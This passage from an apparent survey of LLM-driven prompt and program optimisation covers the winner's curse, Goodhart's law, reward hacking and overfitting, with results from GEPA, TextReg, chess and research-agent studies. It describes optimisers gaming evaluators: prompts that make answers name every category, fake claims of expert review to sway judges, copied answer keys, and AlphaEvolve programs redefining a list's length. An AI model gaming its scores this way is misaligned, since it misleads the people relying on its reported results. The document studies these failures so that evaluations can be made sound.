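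The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Let $a$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$M_a - Q_a \;\ge\; M_a - Q_b \;\ge\; M_b - Q_b$$

The left step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $a$, and the right step because $a$ scored at least as high as $b$. The final term is the error of a candidate chosen without using the scores, so it averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more. The proof assumes only that the scores are unbiased, so the errors don't have to be normal or independent.

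### How large the illusion is

Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.70, and the evaluator runs each one on 24 pass-or-fail tasks. The standard error, the typical size of $\varepsilon$, is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 24} \approx 0.094$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of $K$ candidates should score about $0.70 + 0.094\,\kappa_K$, where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

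| Tasks | Standard error | Expected score, best of 10 | Expected score, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.094 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

With 24 tasks, the highest-scoring of a hundred equally good rewrites appears to gain 23 points. This estimate uses the normal approximation, which slightly overstates the top score, giving 0.93 where an exact calculation gives 0.91.

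Real candidates are also rewrites of one another, so they tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If they share half of the error variance, the best of 100 should score about 0.87. Real differences between candidates reduce the illusion too, but less than one might hope. Smith and Winkler (2006) give an example with three options whose true values are one standard error apart. The best option wins 73% of the time, but the winner's value is still overestimated by 0.54 standard errors on average. The 2006 paper put this figure at 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

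The same model also gives the share of an observed advantage that is real. Suppose true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ and the error with standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$, both normally distributed. For a candidate that scores $d$ above the average, the expected true advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\; d$$

With $\sigma_Q = 0.03$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 0.09$, the fraction is $0.0009/0.0090$, or one tenth. If a candidate scores 15 points above the average, its true quality is probably about 1.5 points above the average. Using four times as many tasks would halve $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and raise the fraction to 31%.

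Animal breeders use this formula to predict how much of a prize animal's advantage its offspring will inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to models that rewrite their own instructions. When 16 tasks were used to select the winning rewrite, between 1% and 51% of its advantage over the others was real, depending on the model and the type of task. Across nine settings, the formula's predictions of this share were off by about six percentage points on average.

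### Keeping whatever scores higher

Checking only that a rewrite scores higher than the current version is a weak test when most rewrites make the text worse, as they did in Hu and Tang's experiments. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version.

Suppose rewrites lose 2 points on average, their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement error is 9 points. By Hu and Tang's formula, a rewrite's expected true effect is only positive if its measured gain exceeds

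$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_Q^2} = 2 \times \frac{81}{9} = 18 \text{ points}$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect, here −2. A rewrite that scores 10 points higher is still more likely to be a step backwards than forwards. This holds for a single decision on fresh tasks, with independent errors.

Most loops reuse the same tasks in every round, which creates many more opportunities for a change to score higher by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports only those that reach significance. In experiments where no large improvement was available, the keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these changes brought no gain on a separate set of problems.

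Reusing tasks can also block real progress. Suppose a prompt with a true accuracy of 0.70 scores 0.84 by luck and becomes the current version. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 0.75 will usually score below 0.84 on the same tasks, so the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possibility *lock-in*. It depends on how much of the current prompt's luck carries over to the rewrite, and their experiments don't isolate the effect.

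Even a large test set can give an inflated score if someone also uses it to choose the prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) looked at 12 prompt searches for detecting toxic text in several languages, and asked whether the optimiser had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. On 1,000 test examples, the best of the 5 to 17 prompts in each search seemed to beat the returned one by 0.021. This gain was due to chance. When the researchers picked the best prompt on one half of the examples and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the difference was −0.001.

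*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of the candidate that happened to win from the performance of the whole search procedure, which is the average result on fresh cases if someone reran the search with the same budget and used whatever it returned. Someone deciding whether to pay for a search needs to know the procedure's performance.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

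More tasks would eventually remove this luck, but they wouldn't make the score measure the right thing. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms.

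*Regressional* Goodhart is a more general form of the winner's curse. Any proxy imperfectly related to the goal contains some error, and selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In text optimisation, the error includes both luck on a small test and lasting differences between the score and the goal. The prompt that labels the most complaints correctly may not be the one that gets the most complaints settled, no matter how many complaints the shop tests it on.

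*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the score and the goal were related. Suppose an evaluator rewards short answers. Among ordinary answers of 50 to 300 words, the shorter ones may well be clearer. But the search can continue until the executor answers every question in one word, and nobody had checked whether the relationship held for answers that short.

Splitting the data into training and test cases doesn't necessarily expose this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the researchers split their sample properly and the model accurately predicts the results of different treatments on ordinary data. The optimiser still picks a treatment that achieves nothing. The model ranks that treatment highest because its prediction is badly wrong in a region with very little data. An LLM judge that agrees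 with people about typical answers could fail in the same way on the unusual answers that a search produces.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the score without changing what made the score informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may come to treat length as a sign of quality. A candidate prompt that instructs the executor to write 500 words will get longer answers, but it won't give the executor any more information to put in them. The score can rise this way even when the answers aren't extreme, for example when one is padded from 100 words to 200.

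*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent that responds to the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where an incentive leads an agent to raise the measure in a way the official hadn't considered. A proposer told to raise a score is in the same position as the breeders. It might write a prompt that has the executor end each answer by claiming that an expert has already checked it, which might lead the judge to give a higher score. The 2022 scaling study left out adversarial Goodhart because its models weren't powerful enough for such strategies, but the models that people now use as proposers are.

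El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how likely very large errors in the score are (the tail of the error's distribution).

A flaw in an evaluator produces a tail of this kind. Most candidates get roughly the right score, but a very few bad ones get the maximum. Suppose one rewrite in 1,000 triggers such a flaw. A search with 10 candidates has a 1% chance of finding it, a search with 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one with 5,000 has a 99% chance. Once the search finds the flaw, it will rank that candidate above every accurately scored one. More search then makes the expected result worse, unlike in the simple model with normal errors.

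### When is a score safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They work in reinforcement learning, where a *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions and $J(\pi)$ is the reward that it earns on average. Let $J_1$ be the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

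$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the one neglected room can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

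Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that unhackable proxies hardly exist if policies can vary continuously, for example by acting at random with any chosen probability. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

In a simplified case, the best policy earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, and the worst earns 0 on both. A third policy earns 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A fourth tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to follow the best policy or the worst, so it averages 0.5 on both measures. The proxy ranks the third policy above the fourth, but the true reward ranks it below. Whenever the two measures give a policy different values, some mixture of the best and worst policies will fall between those values, and the measures will disagree about which of the two is better.

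This theorem doesn't transfer directly to text, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, and with a fixed executor each prompt gives one policy. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a condition they had overlooked, which excludes sets whose policies differ only along a single line. But the proof finds the proxy by adjusting the true reward until two policies tie, so it doesn't help someone who can't write down the true reward. It also gives no reason to think that a particular test suite or judge is unhackable.

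The definition is also very strict, because one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In text optimisation, the starting prompt is a natural reference, so the test is whether the search left its users worse off than keeping that prompt would have.

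Biddulph and Carroll call a behaviour reward hacking only if it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The definition used here also covers changes that raise the proxy but leave the true reward the same, because a search that uses up its budget on them has still failed.

### Four failures and how to tell them apart

Most misleading scores come from one of four failures, and the complaints prompt could suffer from any of them.

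- In *lucky selection*, the shop keeps one of 50 equally good rewrites because it happened to score highest.
- In *overfitting to the search cases*, the proposer reads a misfiled complaint about a blue teapot and adds a rule that teapots belong under delivery. The prompt gets that complaint right every time and is no better at sorting others.
- In *exploiting a flaw in the evaluator*, the prompt has the executor name all three categories every time, and the evaluator gives it full marks.
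- In *scoring the wrong thing*, the prompt really does label the complaints as the shop asked. Refunds for late parcels go to delivery, but only the billing staff can issue refunds, so customers wait longer than before.

Four tests separate them:

| Failure | Rerun the same cases | Try new cases from the same source | Mark the outputs more carefully | Measure the actual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
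| Lucky selection | Gain shrinks if answers vary between runs | Gain shrinks | Gain stays | Little or no gain |
| Overfitting | Gain stays | Gain shrinks | Gain stays | Little or no gain |
| Evaluator flaw | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain shrinks | No gain, or harm |
| Wrong thing | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | No gain, or harm |

Repeating the evaluation is the easiest way to check whether a higher score was luck. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) used an evolutionary search to design systems in which small models write code. It ran each design only once on 25 problems, so one lucky answer would raise the score by 4 points. When the researchers averaged five runs of their main configurations, the scores fell by 5% to 7%.

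If the executor always gives the same answer to the same complaint, a rerun gives the same score, so luck and overfitting both show up only on new complaints. Many people therefore call both overfitting. To tell them apart, the shop can score the rejected rewrites on the new complaints too. If only the winner's score drops, to about the level of the others, the winner was lucky. If all the scores drop, the proposer has probably been writing rules for the complaints it read.

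To find an evaluator flaw, someone who knows what the rule is meant to require has to mark a sample of outputs by hand. If that person agrees with the evaluator and customers are still no better off, the rule is wrong. The distinction between a flawed evaluator and a wrong rule isn't always clear. It depends on whether the rule's writer would call the output a cheat or would realise that the rule required it.

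These problems need different remedies, and an artefact can have several of them at once. A larger test set reduces the effects of luck and overfitting but doesn't fix the other two problems. If the evaluator is flawed, a larger test set only makes the false result look more certain.

### Is a language model safer than blind mutation?

A search that uses only random changes and a score can exploit an evaluator without understanding it. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment in which such a search evolved a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of producing its own.

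A language model may find a flaw in the evaluator much sooner because it can read the evaluator's output. If the feedback on a complaint is "correct: the answer contains 'billing'", the proposer can guess that the evaluator only looks for the word, and its next prompt can make every answer name all the categories. The feedback that makes a search efficient can also reveal how the evaluator works. The model has probably also read about many such tricks, so it doesn't have to invent them.

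Against this, a model's rewrites resemble what people would write, which makes some kinds of overfitting less likely. A standard result in learning theory, called a PAC-Bayes bound, expresses this. For a prompt $h$ tested on $m$ examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{-\log P(h) + \log (m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability that a language model assigned to the prompt before anyone looked at those examples. A natural prompt has a higher probability, so its allowance for error is smaller, even if a long search produced it. Strings from blind mutation would be so improbable that the bound would be too loose to be useful.

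Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested a bound of this type on hate speech detection. A search for accuracy alone returned a less natural prompt, a long question about "hatred or prejudice towards a specific group", with 8.7% error in training and 14.1% on the test. A search that minimised the bound returned "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher error in training (13.1%) but a lower one on the test (11.2%). The bound was very loose, guaranteeing only an error below 46.8%. The comparison covers a single dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

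A good proposer also needs fewer candidates, so luck inflates the best score less. In the example with 24 tasks, the best of 10 equally good candidates scores 14 points above its true accuracy. The same formula gives about 40 points for the best of 100,000, but a candidate with a true accuracy of 70% can score at most 30 points above it, so the search would find many candidates with perfect scores.

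A language model is therefore probably safer than blind mutation when the risk is luck or overfitting, but more dangerous when the evaluator has a flaw. If the rule is wrong, the model could be either safer or more dangerous. A proposer given information about why the shop sorts complaints might detect that late refunds are going to the wrong staff, but one given only labels and scores cannot.

Before the current optimisers existed, researchers noticed that models can exploit a score without any training. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues named this *in-context reward hacking*. In one of their examples, an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Text optimisers also respond to feedback in the model's context, but they save the result in an artefact, so it affects every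 later use.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) builds on that work and compares three places where optimisation can happen: a model's weights, the choice among its outputs, and a persistent prompt. Staying close to the original behaviour limits how far the evaluator and the goal can disagree. But Wahi shows that distance alone can't establish which method is safest, because safety also depends on where the evaluator's flaw is. For instance, a flaw that takes one odd sentence to exploit may be easy to reach by rewriting a prompt, even if the model would almost never produce the behaviour unprompted.

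The proposer's instructions matter too. Biddulph and Carroll asked the proposer to look for ways to hack the reward in most of their GEPA runs. Those runs show that a capable proposer can find and describe exploits when asked, but not how often it would do so with ordinary instructions. Measuring that would require testing an ordinary proposer, one that knows the intended goal and a random mutator on the same flawed evaluator, and counting how many candidates each needs before it finds the flaw.

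## Do the gains hold on cases the search has not seen?

Part of a gain usually carries over to new questions of the same kind. In one study from late 2026, the average gain on new questions was about half the gain on the cases used to choose the prompt. In another from the same period, it was about two thirds. Gains are less dependable when the task changes, and a prompt that helps one model can hurt another.

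### A research agent tested on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans the work and one for a researcher that does the searching. Each report gets a score between 0 and 1:

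$$R = g\,(0.25\,\ell + 0.30\,r + 0.30\,s + 0.15\,n)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a report with a wrong answer scores 0 however good its citations are. The next three terms are the shares of citations with a working link ($\ell$), a relevant source ($r$) and a source that supports the specific claim ($s$). The last term, $n$, is a score for correct numbering. LLM judges decide $r$, $s$ and, in close cases, $g$.

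The team used 24 tasks from 12 topics for feedback, 24 from another 12 for validation and 500 from a further 254 for the final test. They assigned whole topics to each set because several questions can come from the same article, and a random split would have put questions about one article in more than one set.

In 240 rollouts, GEPA produced six new candidates. The best one raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of only 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two more runs with different random seeds gave similar results:

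| Run | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 |

All three test gains were clearly above zero, so the optimisation worked. But the validation gains were about twice as large on average, and they poorly predicted which run would do best on the test. Run 3 had the smallest validation gain but beat run 1 on the test.

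The improvement was also uneven. In run 1, 287 of the 500 test tasks scored higher with the new prompts and 147 scored lower. The new prompts make the agent put its answer first, which usually helps. But sometimes the agent commits to a wrong answer where it used to hedge, and it loses the whole score for that task.

### An answer key that earned nothing

GEPA's proposer reads the training questions and their answers, and in this study it copied many of them into the prompts. The winning prompts list these questions and answers, with the addresses of the sources, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". One entry gives the number of languages a particular model supports. The lists appeared in the first accepted rewrite, and in the winning candidate they take up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's.

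Lumer and colleagues tested whether the lists raised the score by running the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on unrelated topics. They also wrote 96 new questions about the training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics with answers in the prompt and 0.154 on the others, so the lists had no visible benefit even on the topics they covered. Some entries in the lists didn't match the official answers.

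One likely reason is that there was very little to gain. With either prompt, the agent already answered 22 of the 24 training questions (92%) correctly, and the rest of the score depends on citations. The check is also small. If scores on those 24 questions vary as much as test scores do, the 95% interval around 0.090 runs from about −0.04 to 0.22, so the team could have missed a moderate benefit.

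Copying answers can raise accuracy a lot when the executor would otherwise often be wrong. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) deliberately gave an optimiser the test questions as feedback. Accuracy on those questions reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the optimiser didn't have them.

### Why the validation gain was too large

Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference between the validation and test gains to the winner's curse. GEPA picked the best of several candidates on a small validation set with a noisy judge, so the winner was probably lucky. They argue against memorisation because the answer key brought no gain, and because the difference varied from 0.034 to 0.160 between runs, which would be odd if it measured how much the prompts had memorised.

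A simpler argument against memorisation is that the validation topics don't overlap with the training topics either, so answers copied from the training questions couldn't have helped any more in validation than in the test.

The scoring formula also makes a sample of 24 tasks noisier than its size suggests, because each right answer adds about 0.85 to a task's score. When the team rescored the prompts on the validation tasks, the share of right answers rose from 87.5% to 100%, or three more tasks out of 24. Those three tasks added about 0.1 to the average score, which is half of the validation gain. On 200 of the test tasks, the share of right answers rose by only 3 percentage points.

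The judge's noise may matter less than Lumer and colleagues suggest. They write that repeated scoring would shrink the difference between the validation and test gains, and they leave this for future work, but one of their own experiments scored every report three times. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.049 in that experiment and by 0.043 with single scoring, so judging the same few reports more carefully doesn't make up for having few tasks.

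### Itemised feedback and a single number

Lumer and colleagues then varied what the evaluator returned. They ran GEPA twice with each of four versions and tested all the resulting prompts on the same 120 new tasks, using one standard evaluator.

| Feedback during the search | Average validation gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised, finely graded | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Itemised, only three score levels | 0.150 | 0.079 |
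| Itemised, each report scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| A single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

They conclude that itemised feedback makes the gains transfer. This makes sense because if the feedback says that a cited page didn't support the claim, the proposer can add a rule that the agent must check pages before citing them. If the feedback is only a score of 0.6, the proposer has to guess what went wrong, and the resulting changes may suit the validation tasks by chance.

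But each version had only two runs. In one of the single-number runs, GEPA didn't accept any improvement, so the negative average depends on the other run. The experiment is decent evidence that itemised feedback helps, which fits what Agrawal and colleagues found with circle packing and kernels, but it's weak evidence that optimising with a single number makes prompts worse.

The team also tested whether someone could get the same gains without a search. The useful rules in the winning prompts are easy to state: put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the page supports the claim, cite only pages in the collection, and number the citations in order. On 100 test tasks, a prompt with these rules and no answer key gained 0.047, about 57% of the 0.083 gained by the full winning prompt.

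Lumer and colleagues call this prompt hand-written, but they made it by deleting the answer key from the winning prompt, so its result doesn't show that a person would have thought of these rules beforehand. The gain of 0.047 has a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.011 to 0.106). Deleting the answer key removed 43% of the winning prompt's gain, which suggests the key was useful, but with only 100 tasks that loss could also be due to chance.

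### How much survives in other studies

Mitra and Mahmud measured the same thing on five benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the proposer and two smaller models as executors. Their searches returned 17 rewritten prompts, which gained 7.9 percentage points on average in validation and 5.2 on held-out tests. Of the 12 prompts that improved in validation, nine also improved on the test and the other three each scored one question lower.

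The proposer in this study also received the validation questions as feedback, so one would expect some overfitting to them. Its instructions prohibited reusing any question's scenario. Mitra and Mahmud checked the 19 final prompts, including two that the search had left unchanged, and found no eight-word passage copied from a question, but this check wouldn't catch a paraphrase.

They also counted how many individual answers changed, which an average score does not show. The table shows some of their results, with gains in percentage points.

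| Task and executor | Validation gain | Test gain | Test answers fixed | Test answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 mini | 20.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Six academic subjects, GPT-4o mini | 5.5 | 2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 mini | 14.3 | 23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Protecting private information, GPT-4.1 mini | 23.3 | 26.3 | 10 | 0 |

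GPT-4.1 mini got one more of the 49 hearsay questions right, fixing seven errors but making six new ones. The new errors may bother people who already rely on a system more than the fixes please them. Some of the changes are due to chance, since answers can change when the same prompt runs twice.

The gains held up best on the last two tasks in the table. Both depend on following a procedure, such as removing names from a request, and a prompt can describe a procedure that works on every case. It is harder to write an instruction that makes a model better at hearsay law, so a rewrite mostly changes which borderline cases the model gets right.

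Mitra and Mahmud told the proposer which answers its last edit had fixed and which it had broken. In five runs on the hearsay task, this reduced the number of training answers that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points both with and without it.

A very small development set can fail to separate a good rewrite from a bad one. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used a search modelled on GEPA to rewrite the prompts for a panel of three agents that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Two sets of rewritten prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right. On 120 new cases, one got 71 right and the other got 61, while the original prompts got 64. The gain from 64 to 71 isn't statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives Ji tested, although a second set of 120 cases gave a similar gain.

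*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025) reports overfitting with beam search, which keeps the few best prompts in each round. On a reasoning task, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.80 in development and from 0.20 to 0.50 on the test. This was a student project with five development questions and ten test questions per task, so the gains were two more right answers in development and three more on the test. Overfitting is a reasonable explanation, particularly since one of the available edits adds examples to the prompt, but there were too few questions to show it.

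The results for whole agents are much worse. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build an agent that meets a written requirement on cases the builder hasn't seen. The best builder averaged 19.1 when creating an agent, and the best score for editing an existing one was 31.6. When the task was to optimise an agent, no builder closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. The low scores partly reflect overfitting, because builders often fitted their agents to the visible cases, but some builders also delivered code that looked complete and didn't work.

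### How prompts become bloated

Optimised prompts tend to grow because a proposer usually responds to a failure by adding a rule. A useless rule seldom lowers the score enough to show up on a small validation set, and most evaluators don't score length, so later rewrites keep the rule and add more.

In Lumer and colleagues' main run, the two prompts grew from 1,069 words in total to 3,611 in the winning candidate. The proposer then wrote two longer candidates, with more copied facts and more instructions marked "CRITICAL", and both scored lower in validation. Lumer and colleagues take this as evidence that bloat hurts performance, but drops of 0.03 and 0.07 on 24 tasks could easily be noise. The increase in token use is clearer, as the winning prompts used 32% more tokens per question, partly because the agent retrieved more text.

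Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, argue that length does the most damage when the added rules are narrow. They define the inefficiency of a prompt $p$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p| \times (1-\bar{s}(p))$$

where $|p|$ is its length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A prompt with 100 tokens and rules that apply to 80% of inputs has an inefficiency of 20. If it grows to 300 tokens and the average falls to 40%, the figure is 180. For a task that involves counting objects, a broad rule would be to list the items one by one before counting. A narrow rule would be to count tomatoes as vegetables, which helps with one training question and is a distraction in most others.

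Nobody can measure $\bar{s}$ directly, so their system, TextReg, relies on a language model's judgement. Like TextGrad, it improves a prompt using written criticism. Before each rewrite, a model sorts the criticism into general rules, patches for particular cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also keeps a list of past rules and how often each has come up, because advice that recurs on different examples is more likely to be general. After the rewrite, the system checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or its rules have become narrower. If so, it adds an instruction to make the next version shorter or more general, unless the task needs the extra detail.

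Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then used them on puzzles with five or seven. With two of the models they tested, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 steps, while accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and reached 47.0% accuracy. Another optimiser, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%, so keeping a prompt short isn't enough to match TextReg's accuracy.

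An ordinary held-out test wouldn't have revealed the problem. On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2% on one task and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. TextReg did about 2 points worse than TextGrad on these puzzles because its prompts are more general.

The averages over all the five- and seven-object puzzles and four small models are also informative:

| Method | Average accuracy |
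|---|---|
| Fixed prompt to think step by step | 53.3% |
| TextGrad | 53.3% |
| TextGrad with a penalty for length | 55.5% |
| TextGrad, choosing among eight rewrites per step | 57.9% |
| TextReg | 60.2% |

On these harder puzzles, TextGrad's optimisation produced no gain on average. Penalising length helped a little. Choosing among eight rewrites at each step helped more and closed two thirds of the gap to TextReg, even though the model making the choice had no instructions about length or generality.

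These tests changed the model as well as the difficulty of the puzzles, because the executor during optimisation was Qwen2.5-7B, which is not among the four models in the table. When Fu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B for both optimisation and testing, TextReg's lead over TextGrad on one of the seven-object tasks fell from 10.3 points to 3.2. When they did the same with Phi-3.5-Mini, TextReg went from 0.6 points behind to 1.7 ahead. Some of the apparent failure on harder puzzles may therefore come from prompts that don't suit another model.

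### What a mathematical guarantee assumes

The PAC-Bayes bound that Madras and colleagues tested limits how much worse a prompt can do on new cases than on those used to choose it. It assumes that the known cases are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, so it can't cover a prompt chosen on three-object puzzles and then used on seven-object puzzles. In Lumer and colleagues' study, the 24 validation tasks came from only 12 topics, so they weren't fully independent.

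The bound is also weak for long prompts, because a language model gives them a lower probability. The natural logarithm of that probability was −17.4 for "Is this hate speech?" and −83.3 for the longer question that a search for accuracy had found. With 160 cases and 90% confidence, the simplest version of the bound allows 28 percentage points of extra error on the short prompt and 53 on the long one.

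For a prompt of 3,600 words, like the winning pair in the research agent study, the bound is useless in practice. Even if a language model had given each word a generous average probability of 37%, the logarithm of the prompt's probability would be about −3,600. Reducing the allowance to 10 points would then take around 180,000 cases.

A held-out test is much more efficient. If someone finishes the search, picks one prompt and then runs it on 160 new cases, the corresponding allowance is 8.5 points, whatever the prompt's length. The guarantee still requires independent cases from the same source, and it no longer holds if anyone uses the results to choose between prompts.

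Optimising the bound might still be useful, but the evidence is weak. In Madras and colleagues' comparison, the test errors of all the prompts have overlapping confidence intervals.

### Does a prompt tuned for one model work for another?

Companies often replace their models, so it matters whether an optimised prompt still helps on a new model. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, using 1,118 chess puzzles, half for optimisation and half for testing. They ran six optimisers, including GEPA, on eight models, at a total cost of about $800 for the study. Every search began with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move".

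Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest average gain, from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved. Three other models had a statistically significant gain with at least one optimiser, though the significance tests were not corrected for the number of comparisons. No optimiser raised the average for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The team then tested the best prompt from each of seven models across the models, for 49 pairs of prompt and model. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and didn't change in two. Many of the changes are tiny (one puzzle is worth 0.18 points).

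The prompt with the largest gain on the model it was optimised for, Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the other seven models. This may be because the optimiser that worked best for Flash Lite wrote prompts made up mostly of worked examples, which can affect models very differently. An optimiser that only adds worked examples raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6 points but cut Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%.

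The prompt that transferred best was found by a search on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models in the study. It raised accuracy on all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, more than the 16.3% it averaged with the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make formatting mistakes. A search on Jev therefore can't improve accuracy by fixing the answer format, and may be more likely to find chess advice that other models can use too.

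Lesort and colleagues chose the seven prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, so luck inflated the gains on the original models. The transfer tests used the same puzzles, so a prompt that happens to suit them could score well on several models.

Other studies have found more consistent transfer. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, and the written advice for one code repository helped a second model. Those texts explain how to do a task, such as what to look for in a second search, and any capable model can follow them. Models that already know how to look for checks and captures in chess need a reminder less, and a long prompt may interfere with the approach they used without it.

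Prompts that worked better on puzzles didn't clearly improve the models' play either. Lesort and colleagues had three models play up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from ten starting positions, and measured how much worse each move was than the best available. Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 0.56 to 0.53 of a pawn, which is within the variation between runs, and its illegal moves rose from 5 to 10.

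## How do flaws in the evaluator corrupt the result?

A test on new cases exposes luck and overfitting, but it can miss a fault in the evaluator. In most of the documented failures, the search exploited a seemingly tiny gap between what the evaluator checked and what its author meant it to check.

### What eleven mathematicians ran into

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. In this setup, AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluator, but it can control what its program submits for scoring. One mathematician described a program that created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". Python lets a program define a new type of object and set the number reported as its length. The evaluator checked that number, but the mathematician meant the count of items in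 the list. Google's specialists had earlier seen programs get high scores by returning a type of value that the evaluator wasn't written to handle.

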